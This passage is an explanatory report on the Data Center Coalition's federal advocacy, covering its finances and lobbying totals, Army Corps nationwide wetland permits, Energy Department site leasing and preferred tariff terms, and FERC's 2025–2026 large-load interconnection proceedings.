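# The Data Center Coalition's federal advocacy on AI infrastructure, permitting and energy

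## The coalition and the federal rules it wants changed

The Data Center Coalition is the main trade association of the US data-center industry. Its members, which include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, own, operate or rent the large buildings of servers that run cloud services and artificial intelligence. The coalition lobbies counties, states and the federal government. Since late 2024, it has asked the federal government for faster environmental permits, sites on federal land and quicker connections to the electric grid. It has also objected to federal rules on power costs that apply to data centers but not to other large users of electricity.

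Data centers have become a subject of energy policy because they use so much electricity. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2025), written for members of Congress, puts their share of US electricity use at about 4.4 percent in 2023 and cites projections of up to 12 percent by 2028. Analysts usually use "hyperscale" only for sites that draw more than 100 megawatts, roughly as much as 80,000 homes.

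### From Virginia to Washington

Josh Levi founded the coalition in 2019 and still leads it. He had spent nearly 20 years at the Northern Virginia Technology Council, a regional trade group, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026). The coalition's office is in Leesburg, Virginia, in a county with more than 200 data centers. Levi told Axios (2025) that the pandemic ended his plan to start in Virginia and expand over time.

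At first, an outside company, Center Strategies LLC, ran the Data Center Coalition under a management agreement, according to the coalition's first tax return, published on Siviq, a database of nonprofit filings. In its 2022 return, the coalition described its job as educating "state and local government officials". In its 2024 return, also on Siviq, it changed the phrase to "government officials".

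Membership in the Data Center Coalition is mainly for large operators. Its *Membership Opportunities* page lists six tiers, four of them for owners and operators. The top three require at least 150 megawatts of capacity across several US markets, and the fourth requires one working facility and real steps toward 75 megawatts. The fifth is for companies that own or lease at least 50 megawatts for their own use, and the sixth is for developers who expect to open a facility within two years. The coalition excludes companies whose main business is cryptocurrency mining or trading in land. Suppliers other than utilities can join a separate advisory council. Under the bylaws adopted in 2024, every member of the two highest classes may nominate a director, while the lowest class of owners and operators shares two board seats from 2026.

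In a submission to Nevada's legislature, the Data Center Coalition counted 35 owners and operators among those it represents. It attaches a disclaimer to such documents. *DCC Comments on the Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), sent to the Department of Energy, includes a footnote saying that the coalition's testimony and comments "do not necessarily reflect the views of each individual DCC member". A request from the coalition is therefore weak evidence of what Google or Amazon wants on a given point. *Amidst Boom, Data Center Lobby Expands Its Influence, Spending, and Tactics* (Hendrix, 2025), an investigation of the coalition, quotes Ben Inskeep of Citizens Action Coalition describing interests that are "sometimes aligned, and sometimes competing". His consumer group negotiated with the industry over grid-connection terms in Indiana, in a case where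 Google and Amazon each filed their own testimony in addition to the coalition's.

### Money and lobbying

The coalition's revenue roughly tripled in 2023, to more than $2.5 million, and rose another 85 percent in 2024, to $4,671,201. Hendrix compared the 2023 figure with $582,558 for 2022, which exaggerates the growth. Both numbers are in the tax returns, but the coalition changed its accounting year in 2022, and the smaller figure covers only July to December. ProPublica's *Data Center Coalition* page, which collects the returns, lists another $706,223 for the twelve months before that, so revenue across the two returns averaged about $860,000 a year. The staff grew from three employees in the half-year return to 11 in 2024 and, by Levi's count, 15 in September 2025.

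The coalition's federal lobbying grew sharply later. Its registration as an employer of in-house federal lobbyists took effect in January 2025. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, has totals for the first three quarters of that year. Larreal, Dayak and Lozada review disclosures for the fourth quarter in *Utility and AI interests are spending millions lobbying Congress, Trump*. Bisnow's *Data Center Lobbying Muscle Shifts To Statehouses As Local Battles Boil*, a trade-press article that cites OpenSecrets, gives a figure for early 2026.

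| Quarter | Coalition's federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $123,000 | OpenSecrets |
| Second, 2025 | $125,000 | OpenSecrets |
| Third, 2025 | $360,000 | OpenSecrets |
| Fourth, 2025 | more than $500,000 | Larreal and colleagues |
| First, 2026 | $420,000 | Bisnow |

The total for 2025 is at least $1.1 million. The fourth-quarter number is the least certain because Larreal and colleagues did not say whether they added the reports of outside lobbying firms to the coalition's own. If they did, some fees may have been counted twice. Even so, spending clearly rose, and in early 2026 it was more than three times the level a year earlier.

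Lobbying disclosure reports list the topics a group lobbied on and the offices it contacted, but give only one spending total for the quarter. They therefore don't show how much the coalition spent on a particular topic, such as wetland permits. Federal law does not treat written comments in a public proceeding as lobbying contacts, so the reports also leave out the comments in which the coalition has made many of its most detailed requests. The coalition's 2024 tax return gives some idea of what this other work cost. It lists $1,317,962 for "regulatory services" in a year when the coalition reported a program of taking part in state and federal proceedings on electricity rates.

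The same return lists $1,630,690 in lobbying and political costs but doesn't divide the total between Washington and the states. If the coalition's federal spending in 2024 ran at the pace of early 2025, about half a million dollars a year, most of the total was spent at the state level. This is a rough inference because the tax and lobbying rules define their terms differently. State campaign money is separate. The coalition's political committee in Virginia took in $490,100 between June 2024 and March 2025, according to VPAP's campaign finance page, *Data Center Coalition*.

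The coalition spends little on federal lobbying compared with its own members. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon spent more than $4 million in the last quarter of 2025. Those totals cover everything the companies lobby on, from antitrust to taxes.

The coalition is also one of many groups lobbying on data centers. *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* (Cama, 2026) counted more than 200 companies and groups that did so between April and June 2026, against fewer than 100 a year earlier. Many of them were not on the industry's side. The count includes utilities, labor unions and the Sierra Club, and some of the lobbying concerned a national moratorium on new construction. *Generative Influence*, by the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, counted individual lobbyists who named data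 centers in their filings and found 68 in 2022 and more than 400 in 2025.

The AI Infrastructure Coalition competes for the Data Center Coalition's role, though Google, Meta, Microsoft and Digital Realty belong to both groups. It started in November 2025 with two former members of Congress, Kyrsten Sinema and Garret Graves, as co-chairs and a Republican campaign strategist, Brian O. Walsh, as executive director. According to Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies*, it planned to promote President Trump's AI Action Plan and to answer growing criticism of the industry. The newer group also includes ExxonMobil and the power companies Duke Energy, Entergy and NextEra. The Data Center Coalition excludes utilities, which leaves it freer to oppose them when the two industries disagree about who should pay for new power lines.

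### Who regulates a data center

Most decisions about a data center are made outside the federal government. Counties and cities decide through zoning whether it can be built. State law governs the siting of most power plants and transmission lines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), and state agencies issue most of the air permits that federal law requires. In Virginia, which had more than 660 data centers in November 2025, the state's environmental agency listed 184 construction air permits for them, and most such permits concerned diesel backup generators.

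States also control retail electricity rates, through utility commissions that decide what a data center pays its local utility and on what terms. The coalition says its members will pay their full cost of service, which includes generation, transmission and distribution, but whether they already do is disputed. Commissions can also impose a minimum-demand charge, which requires a customer to pay for a set share of the power it reserved even if it uses less. Over the coalition's objections, Ohio's commission adopted a plan that puts more of the upfront cost on data centers.

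The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity. Its rules bind the regional grid operators, which run the transmission system and power market across several states. PJM, the most relevant one here, covers 13 states, including Virginia, and the District of Columbia. FERC can shape how these operators plan and charge for new lines, but it can seldom order a line built. It has "backstop" authority to approve a line when a state refuses or fails to act, but only in areas designated by the Department of Energy, which had completed no designations by December 2025.

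A data center on dry private land that buys power from the local utility may need hardly any federal permits. One that fills a wetland, sits on federal land, restarts a nuclear reactor or takes gas from a new interstate pipeline needs at least one, and sometimes several. More projects need them as sites get larger and developers add their own power plants. This is one reason the industry lobbies in Washington. Another is that a change to a FERC rule or a national permit can apply in many states at once, while a change to one state's rules applies only there.

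### The federal procedures

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of a major action, such as granting a permit or leasing land, before it decides. If the agency expects significant effects, it writes an environmental impact statement. If it does not, or is unsure, it can write a shorter environmental assessment. The law applies only to federal agencies' decisions, so a private project that needs no federal permit, land or money does not go through NEPA review.

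A categorical exclusion lets an agency skip both the environmental assessment and the environmental impact statement. It covers a class of actions that the agency has found normally have no significant environmental effect, although the agency must still check for unusual circumstances at the site. Because the agency defines the class in advance, one new exclusion can exempt a whole type of project from detailed review.

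Section 404 of the Clean Water Act requires a permit to put dredged or fill material into protected waters, including many wetlands. The Army Corps of Engineers issues most of these permits. It reviews individual permits case by case, but a nationwide permit is a general permit that lets any project meeting its conditions fill a small area without an individual permit. The Corps already has nationwide permits for power lines and for oil and gas pipelines.

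FAST-41, named after Title 41 of a 2015 transportation law, is a program for selected large projects. A federal council gets the agencies involved to agree on a single schedule and publishes it online, where missed dates are visible. The program doesn't change the legal standard for each permit, so it offers developers only coordination and some pressure on slow agencies.

Interconnection is the study, approval and construction needed to connect a power plant or a large customer to the grid. FERC requires a study of whether a new plant on the transmission system would endanger reliability and what grid upgrades it would need. A large load is a customer that draws so much power that its connection needs special study. At the end of 2025, there was no standard federal process for connecting large loads, and each utility or transmission company followed its own. A federal proposal from October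 2025 would set the threshold for large loads at 20 megawatts.

### Two years to build, ten to connect

The Data Center Coalition argues that these procedures should change because data centers can be built faster than the power infrastructure they need. In its May 2025 comments to the Department of Energy, it wrote that a data center has traditionally taken 18 to 24 months to build, while power infrastructure typically takes three to five years and transmission seven to ten. The coalition said it would ideally like to obtain electricity in about two years.

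The coalition took these rounded industry figures from the consulting firm McKinsey, but the basic gap is not controversial. The Congressional Research Service also found that a data center can typically be built faster than a new power plant, and some developers have told regulators and the press that they build their own power generation because it is quicker than waiting for the utility.

The numbers do not separate time spent on federal review from time spent on state siting, local opposition, construction or waiting for equipment, so they do not show how much of the delay federal rules cause. A faster federal permit would save no time for a transmission line that crosses no federal land and fills no wetland. A change in FERC's rules could reach more projects, but even after a prompt interconnection study, any grid upgrades it identifies still have to be built.

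## Permitting by executive action: what the coalition asked for and what followed

In September 2024, before President Trump returned to office, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, opened an inquiry into data-center growth. Its *Request For Comments on Bolstering Data Center Growth, Resilience, and Security* (2024) listed "restrictive permitting" as a possible obstacle in some local markets, along with limits on energy, land and skilled labor. NTIA asked whether companies were short of chips or fiber-optic cable and which federal, state and local rules stood in their way. It also asked how to manage data centers' greenhouse-gas emissions, and whether new rate structures could let large loads connect without shifting costs to other electricity customers.

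NTIA (2024) set a deadline of November 4, the day before the presidential election. The new administration began its own inquiry in February 2025, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. The coalition sent its comments in March.

### The March 2025 requests

The Data Center Coalition made more than 30 recommendations, some to federal agencies and others to Congress, according to its *AI Action Plan Press Release*. They covered access to power, supply chains and the workforce. On permitting, Hendrix found that the coalition asked for "comprehensive permitting reform", limits on judicial review of permits, and a "Nationwide Permit for Data Centers" under the Clean Water Act.

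The administration could act on some of these requests without Congress, because agencies can write new categorical exclusions and nationwide permits under existing law. Changes to judicial review require legislation, since Congress decides how long opponents have to sue over a permit and what a court may do if they win.

On July 23, 2025, the White House published the AI Action Plan, a list of recommendations, and Trump signed an order, "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure," that gave agencies instructions. *America's AI Action Plan Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, summarizes the plan's permitting proposals. The table compares both documents with the coalition's requests.

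| Coalition's request, March 2025 | Plan and order, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive permitting reform | New NEPA categorical exclusions, wider use of FAST-41, and faster permits or lighter rules under the air, water and toxic-cleanup laws |
| Limits on judicial review | None |
| Nationwide permit for data centers | A review of whether one is needed |
| Workforce | Training programs, which the coalition praised |
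| Power and equipment supply | Some measures, but the coalition asked for more |

The order's fast track is for large projects. Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the threshold as more than 100 megawatts of power for AI. A project can instead qualify with an investment of at least $500 million, according to the Compute Law Blog, an anonymous legal site. The order also covers supporting projects such as power infrastructure, so a developer's new substation or gas plant could benefit too.

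According to the same blog, agencies are to presume that federal funding of less than half a project's cost does not trigger a NEPA review. This would help a developer who takes a federal grant or loan, but not one who needs a federal permit, because the permit can trigger NEPA by itself. The order also revoked a Biden order on AI infrastructure and directed agencies to look for sites on federal land.

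### Did the coalition influence the plan?

In the Data Center Coalition's *AI Action Plan Statement*, Levi said the group was pleased that "many of our policy recommendations were incorporated" into the plan. He did not say which ones or how many, but he singled out workforce training and faster permitting for praise. He also asked Congress and the administration to do more on transmission, grid connections for new energy sources, and supplies of semiconductors and other components.

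Levi also told Hendrix that the coalition had "consulted with OSTP directly", referring to the science office. This is good evidence that the coalition had access to the people preparing the plan, but much weaker evidence that they changed anything because of it, since Levi has an obvious interest in telling his members that their money was well spent.

Many others also answered the science office's inquiry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Business Roundtable, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. Some AI companies made similar requests. Anthropic has asked the government to speed up NEPA reviews through a single "programmatic" study of data centers' environmental effects, and to lease military and Energy Department land for construction. Google's participation is harder to interpret because Google is also a member of the coalition.

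The administration had chosen its direction before the coalition submitted its comments. On his first day in office, January 20, 2025, Trump signed "Unleashing American Energy", an order on faster energy permitting. The coalition's comments praised another of his early orders, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. A plan from this White House would probably have favored faster permits even if the coalition had sent nothing. The coalition's influence is therefore easiest to argue for on narrow, technical items that a White House might not have thought of alone, such as the nationwide permit for data centers.

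### The nationwide permit for data centers

Before it grants an individual Section 404 permit, the Army Corps of Engineers accepts public comments, reviews whether the project is in the public interest, and prepares environmental documents to support its decision. In April 2026, for example, the Corps sought public input on a proposed Google data center, according to Federal News Network's *Army Corps reviews Google data center proposal, seeks public input* (2026). Jay Townsend told the outlet that the focus was on "helping the applicant get to 'yes'" by making sure the proposal complied with the law.

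A developer using a nationwide permit avoids most of this review but must still send the Corps a pre-construction notice for many types of project, including commercial buildings. A district engineer then checks that the project meets the permit's conditions and can add others or require an individual permit. If the engineer does not answer within 45 days of receiving a complete notice, the developer can usually start work. The main exceptions are projects that might affect endangered species or historic sites, which need a written reply.

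The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' own figures support the industry's complaint about delay. In the 2024 fiscal year, the Corps took an average of 253 days to process a standard individual permit and 55 days to process a notice under a nationwide permit, according to its *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026). Waiting eight months for an individual permit is a long delay for an industry that expects to build a data center in 18 to 24 months. But projects that do more damage to wetlands need individual permits, so the two averages cover different kinds of projects, and moving a large data center to a nationwide permit would not necessarily save the full 198 days.

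The Corps also sees a benefit in the nationwide permit being so much faster, because the speed gives developers a reason to redesign their projects to fill less wetland and qualify. A higher acreage limit would weaken that incentive.

The AI Action Plan recommended that the government explore the need for a nationwide permit for data centers and, if the Corps adopted one, make sure it required no pre-construction notice and covered sites the size of a modern AI data center. The order was more cautious, telling the Army to review its existing nationwide permits and determine whether data centers needed their own.

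Eight Democratic senators objected in a letter to the Corps and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on September 9, 2025 (Office of Senator Schiff, 2025). They accepted that the country needs more data centers and can build them quickly. Their main objection rested on the Clean Water Act, which allows nationwide permits only for activities that do minimal harm, both individually and together. They argued that the pre-construction notice is how the Corps checks this, and that it also helps protect endangered species. Without the notice, a large project could avoid individual review and public scrutiny.

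The senators also argued that data centers on sites of more than 1,000 acres were "all but guaranteed" to do more than minimal harm. This is less convincing, because the existing limit applies to the acres of protected water lost, not the size of the site. A 1,000-acre project on dry farmland might fill no wetland. Their observation that data centers' effects "can vary wildly" is a better argument against a single permit that requires no notice, since no one at the Corps would look at a site before construction began.

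### What the Corps adopted

The Corps published its new nationwide permits on January 8, 2026. They took effect on March 15 and last for five years. The Corps reissued 56 permits and created one for projects that help fish get past dams and other barriers. It added "data centers (to include for example, artificial intelligence and machine learning facilities)" to the examples in Nationwide Permit 39, which covers commercial and institutional developments, rather than creating a separate permit for them.

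The coalition's request produced little. Permit 39 still requires a pre-construction notice in every case and still limits the loss of protected, non-tidal water to half an acre (about 2,000 square meters). The new wording confirms that a data center counts as a commercial development, but there was already little doubt about that. The permit's list of examples is not exhaustive, and before the Corps changed the wording, the law firm Vorys had described the permit as the usual one for data centers in Ohio.

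Some accounts made the change sound larger than it was. Willson (2026), in *Army Corps to offer streamlined water permits for data centers*, reported that the government was making data centers eligible for the program. NRDC's *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands*, a statement by an environmental group, described a "separate nationwide permit pathway" for data centers. The Corps' list of 57 permits does not include a separate permit for them. The law firm Sidley's *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications* (2026) calls the changes "modest", which is closer to the text.

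Even the new wording is hard to attribute to the White House. The Corps said it added data centers because "a few commenters" had suggested it, and did not name them. The comment period had closed on July 18, 2025, five days before the plan and the order came out. The timing also helps explain why the Corps did not issue a separate nationwide permit for data centers. By law, it must give notice and an opportunity for a public hearing before issuing a nationwide permit, and its June 2025 proposal had not included one for data centers.

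Many commenters asked the Corps to raise the half-acre limit to three acres across the program, and one asked for a one-acre limit for permit 39. The Corps refused, saying that the existing limits and notices keep the harm minimal, as the law requires. It added that its districts can issue regional permits with limits of one or two acres where local conditions allow.

### A second attempt

On March 16, 2026, the day after the new permits took effect, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers asked for ideas to make the program more efficient. *US Army Corps of Engineers seeks public comments on potential future changes* (2026) invited suggestions for entirely new permits, with comments due by May 15. Willson (2026) reported in *Energy, AI groups call for expanding streamlined water permits* that lobbyists for AI data centers, mining companies and other industries responded by asking for wider use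 of the permits.

Fourteen other trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Home Builders, made the most explicit request for a separate data-center permit in a joint letter (Industry Coalition, 2026). The Data Center Coalition did not sign it. The groups also asked for higher acreage limits and more freedom to combine nationwide and individual permits in one project. Currently, if one part of a project exceeds the limit, the whole project often needs an individual permit.

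These groups argued that higher limits would be safe because most projects under nationwide permits already do far less damage than the rules allow. But if most projects fall well below half an acre, a higher limit would help few of them, and the figures don't cover the larger projects that the current limit excludes.

A modest increase in permit 39's limit would not help some of the biggest data centers either. To build in Effingham County, Georgia, OpenAI needs permission to alter 72 acres of wetlands (Landers, 2026, *OpenAI data center would fill 72 acres of wetlands*). That is 144 times that limit and 24 times the three acres that many commenters wanted. A permit that covered such a project without notice would be very hard to reconcile with the minimal-harm requirement.

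Many developers avoid the delay by filling only wetlands that need no Section 404 permit of any kind. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), the Supreme Court removed federal protection from many wetlands that lack a continuous surface connection to a larger body of water. Willson (2026) reported in *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping* that the narrower law was already letting new data centers move faster through federal permitting. Cline (2026) found in *Inside the federal push for a $6 billion data center* that a change in wetlands policy sped up a $6 billion project in central Arkansas.

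According to *Federal Water Tap, September 8, 2026* (Walton, 2026), EPA and the Corps proposed that month to narrow the definitions in the Clean Water Act further. The proposal probably helps the industry more than the new wording in permit 39, because it could take whole sites out of the Section 404 program. The court decision came two years before the coalition's comments, so the coalition's 2025 campaign could not have caused the decision.

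### Air permits, state reviews and FAST-41

The order also directed EPA to change its regulations to help speed up permits. In January 2026, the agency proposed revising a 2023 rule on Section 401 of the Clean Water Act, under which states and tribes review how projects that need federal permits would affect their waters. EPA said the change would speed up energy and AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal's *EPA Aims to Speed Permitting for Energy, AI Infrastructure With Rule Change* (2026).

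EPA's work on air permits could affect more data centers, since backup generators need air permits even on sites without wetlands. EPA first set up a web page that collects its air permitting guidance, as Steptoe & Johnson's *EPA Launches Resource Page to Support Development and Permitting* describes. In May 2026, it proposed a clearer rule on what developers may build before they have a major air permit. Under the proposal, a company could start building the parts of a project that emit no pollution while it waited for permission to install its turbines or generators.

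Another EPA proposal would end the federal requirement that states notify the public and hold hearings before issuing "minor source" permits, according to S&P Global. Smaller sources of pollution need only these permits, which data centers and their power suppliers often use. EPA was completing the rule in August 2026. States could presumably keep their own hearings.

EPA held a roundtable with the coalition in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *EPA Hands Over AI Data Center Regulation to States and Communities* (2026). EPA had already begun to loosen its approach to early construction, so the meeting did not start that policy, though it may have affected the May proposal. In June, EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin said the agency would not pursue any nationwide environmental requirements aimed at the AI industry.

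FAST-41 also covers at least one data center. The Permitting Council, which runs the program, publishes a schedule for a two-building complex on about 1,300 acres of private land in Pike County, Ohio. The project needs a Section 404 permit. The Corps asked for more time to finish its environmental assessment and decide on the permit, and the council's executive director agreed to extend both dates.

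## The Department of Energy: federal sites and grid connection

The Department of Energy can help data-center developers by leasing them large sites it owns. The Energy Secretary can also help by proposing rules to FERC and asking for a decision by a set date. The Data Center Coalition has filed comments on both.

### Biden's order on federal land

On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden signed an order to lease Defense and Energy Department land to companies that would build large AI data centers there. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), required developers to cover the costs of their projects, bring enough new clean power to match what the data centers used, and meet labor and security standards. The clean-power condition would have been hard to meet with ordinary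 gas turbines.

In a short LinkedIn post the same day, the Data Center Coalition welcomed the order's recognition of the industry's "essential role" in national security and economic competitiveness, and said it looked forward to working with federal policymakers. The post did not discuss the order's conditions. This omission is weak evidence of whether the coalition's members could have accepted them, since a new president was about to take office and might drop the order anyway.

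Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, in his own order on data-center permitting, which kept the idea of using federal land but dropped Biden's conditions. The Department of Energy had started its own search for sites in April, while Biden's order was still formally in force. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) cited Trump's January order on removing barriers to AI leadership as the policy behind it.

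### What developers wanted to know about the sites

The Department of Energy announced its inquiry on April 3, 2025, and named 16 possible locations (*DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country*, 2025). The Federal Register published the inquiry on April 7, though the coalition's reply misdates it to March 7. The department wanted construction to begin at selected sites by the end of 2025 and the data centers to be running by the end of 2027.

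The Data Center Coalition replied on May 7, the last day for comments. Much of its letter lists what a developer would need to know before bidding. The first item was electricity, which the coalition called "the pacing challenge" for new data centers nationwide. It asked the department to explain how it would speed up power supply, permits and the purchase of equipment with long delivery times.

The coalition also asked for 99-year leases. If the law did not allow them, it wanted easy renewals without competition, so that a company would not risk losing the site under a building worth billions of dollars. It asked the department to disclose known or suspected contamination and any cleanup plans, a concern on land once used for nuclear work. It wanted a flexible definition of an "AI data center" because technology changes quickly. This would also let more of the coalition's members compete,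 including those whose buildings mainly run cloud services.

Like Anthropic, the coalition recommended a programmatic NEPA review so that reviews of individual sites would not have to start from scratch. It said a categorical exclusion would be faster still and could save up to three years, but it cited no source for that number. An exclusion would be harder to defend in court, since a project that needs hundreds of megawatts and perhaps its own power plant may well have significant environmental effects.

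The coalition asked for permitting agencies to be fully funded and staffed, which went against the administration's general approach to spending. It suggested that full funding "could mean restoring environmental agency budgets that were previously cut". It also warned that if the department required FedRAMP, the federal security authorization for cloud services, companies without it might wait 12 to 18 months to get it, longer than the time left before construction was supposed to start.

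The department had asked whether data centers could use power flexibly in return for a faster connection. The coalition supported "well-structured, voluntary" demand response, in which customers earn money for cutting their use when the grid is short of power. It stressed that many data centers promise their own customers 99.999 percent uptime, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. That promise applies to the servers, so a site with batteries or generators can leave the grid for longer without breaking it. The coalition's stronger point was that air permits restrict how operators use backup generators.

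On July 24, 2025, the department chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It was still seeking proposals from developers that fall, which left almost no chance of starting construction by the end of the year. The 2027 target was also tight. If a data center takes 18 to 24 months to build, as the coalition says, work had to start by about mid-2026, even if power was ready on time.

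### The coalition's preferred tariff terms

The most detailed part of the letter concerns utility tariffs, the published terms on which a utility serves its customers. The Department of Energy does not set these terms for private utilities, but it had asked which ones would make a service area more or less attractive. The coalition's answers show what it seeks from regulators elsewhere.

| Term | The coalition's preference |
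|---|---|
| Minimum-demand charge | 70 to 80 percent of reserved power, or more if the customer chooses a longer contract |
| Load ramp | A gradual increase to full power, often over up to four years |
| Contract length | 8 to 12 years, with an option to leave after a certain time |
| Exit fee | Based on what the utility invested for the customer, who could transfer unused capacity to someone else |
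| Collateral | None for customers with investment-grade credit or other proof of commercial viability; for the rest, a choice of guarantees, letters of credit, bonds or cash |
| Who the terms cover | Every very large load above a stated size, whatever its industry |

Operators install servers in stages, so without a load ramp a company might owe the minimum charge on a full building while half of it stood empty. The collateral exemption would help Google or Microsoft more than a new developer with no credit rating.

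The minimum-demand charge determines who bears the cost if a data center uses less power than planned. Suppose a customer reserves 300 megawatts but draws only 150, and the utility charges $10 a month for each kilowatt of demand. The customer would owe $1.5 million a month if billed for actual use. A floor of 75 percent of reserved capacity would raise the monthly bill to $2.25 million (for 225 megawatts), and an 85 percent floor would raise it to $2.55 million (for 255 megawatts).

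The higher floor costs this customer another $300,000 a month, or $3.6 million a year. If the utility spends $3 million a month to have the full 300 megawatts ready, it falls $750,000 short under the 75 percent floor and $450,000 short under the 85 percent floor. Other customers or the utility's shareholders have to cover the gap unless the utility can sell the spare capacity. A customer that uses more than 85 percent of what it reserved pays the same under either floor. At 270 megawatts, it would pay $2.7 million a month.

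In November 2025, the Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate, which represents the state's household utility customers, and its Delaware counterpart asked FERC for the higher figure, a floor of at least 85 percent.

The two sides disagree more sharply about equal treatment. The coalition says a utility worried about very large customers should apply the same terms to all of them, because a steel mill that draws 200 megawatts needs wires just as a data center does. In reply comments the next month, the Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate and its allies argued that federal law prohibits only *undue* discrimination. They wrote that nearly all the new large loads in PJM are data centers, and that investment in the industry is speculative enough that a crash could leave others paying for unused equipment.

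That last argument supports strict terms for risky customers more than special terms for one industry. A utility could ask any customer with weak credit for more collateral. But if nearly all the new demand comes from data centers, a neutral rule and a data-center rule would mostly apply to the same projects. The choice would matter most to the few manufacturers that only the neutral rule would cover.

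### The Energy Secretary turns to FERC

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads to the transmission system. He used section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the secretary propose a rule to FERC but leaves the decision to the commission. The proposal covered loads above 20 megawatts, according to FERC, and Wright wanted final action by April 30, 2026.

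Wright had a practical case for directing FERC to act, since developers in some regions wait as long as seven years to connect to the grid, according to *Large Load Reform*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. His legal case was more doubtful because FERC had never claimed authority over connections for customers who consume power. According to JD Supra's *DOE Directs FERC to Take Action on Large Load Interconnection*, Wright argued that these connections are part of interstate transmission service and affect wholesale prices, both of which FERC regulates, and that states would keep control of retail sales and the siting of data centers.

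State regulators rejected this. In *Initial Comments of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners* (2025), their association argued that the Federal Power Act leaves retail service to the states, and that this service includes connecting retail customers of any size. It also argued that a state commission balances costs among households, shops and factories when it sets rates, and can't do this properly if FERC controls the terms for one group.

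The coalition filed its comments on the same day, November 21. According to Utility Dive, it supported a standard process and said that the existing "patchwork" of rules created uncertainty and delayed investment. As conditions, it asked that existing agreements continue on their own terms and that projects at an advanced stage not have to go through new studies. It also wanted the rules to support stand-alone data centers that buy power from the wholesale market, as well as those built next to a power plant.

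The coalition was much more careful about jurisdiction. It urged "a measured approach" that respected the historic balance between federal and state roles, and called states "indispensable partners". NARUC's *Reply Comments of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners* quoted this passage in a list of commenters who shared its concerns or urged caution. But the coalition had not said that FERC lacked authority, so NARUC could cite it as urging caution but not as supporting its legal position. The coalition has reason to avoid a fight with the state commissions, which will continue to set most of its members' rates.

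The coalition's members also wanted different things. Meta warned FERC against a "one-size-fits-all" rule and preferred guidance, best practices and some minimum standards. According to ENR's *Energy Sector Debates New US Rules to Power Up More 'Large Load'*, Microsoft told FERC that the rulemaking could help federal and state regulators work together, and it saw benefits in studying new loads and new power plants together.

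Another difficulty was that Wright's proposal would make large loads pay for all the network upgrades their projects required. In an earlier FERC case, the Data Center Coalition (2025) had argued that the parties that benefit from an upgrade should pay for it. That can mean a smaller bill for a data center, because a new line built for it may also help its neighbors. CSIS's *What's at Stake in FERC's Large Load Proposal?* describes a compromise that state commissions, utilities and technology firms suggested, in which the large load pays first and receives credits later if the upgrade helps the wider system.

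That earlier case concerned data centers next to power plants in PJM. In April 2025, the coalition asked FERC to require PJM to write clear terms for several such arrangements and to pause the case for 90 days of settlement talks. On December 18, 2025, FERC unanimously ordered PJM to write rules for these projects. The order gave the coalition the clarity it had asked for, but independent power producers had also wanted that clarity, and ENR reported that the producers saw the order as a win.

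### The orders of June 18, 2026

FERC missed Wright's April deadline. On June 18, 2026, it issued separate "show cause" orders to the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction instead of one national rule. Such orders require an operator to defend its existing terms or propose better ones. FERC's *From Bottlenecks to Breakthrough* (2026) lists five areas for reform and a 60-day deadline. The operators also had until July 20 to report on how they would secure enough generation, according to Linklaters, a law firm.

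In its order to PJM, FERC found that PJM's tariff lacked enough detail on how large customers apply for transmission service, how PJM studies their requests and how they must operate once connected, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). FERC also found that the tariff did too little to prevent the costs of large loads from being shifted to other customers.

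The law firm White & Case explains that the orders define a large load as one with a peak above 50 megawatts that connects to a line of more than 69 kilovolts. Wright's lower threshold would have covered many midsized factories, and CSIS had found that many commenters favored a cutoff between 50 and 100 megawatts. The definition depends only on size and voltage, so it treats a data center and a steel mill alike, as the coalition wanted.

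The coalition did not get a uniform national process. The orders do not apply to utilities outside the grid operators' regions, such as those in much of the Southeast and West, and each operator can propose its own solution. This outcome is closer to what Meta asked for. The law firm Willkie (2026) argues that FERC made its orders easier to defend against the states by addressing only organizations it already regulates. The firm expects the orders to have little immediate effect on data centers.

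FERC can still impose terms if an operator's answer is inadequate, and Commissioner David LaCerte said it would (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

### PJM and the power to cut off data centers

Faster connections could worsen power shortages. If data centers connect before anyone builds enough power plants, the grid operator may have to cut off some customers. PJM has tried more than once to have new large loads cut off first.

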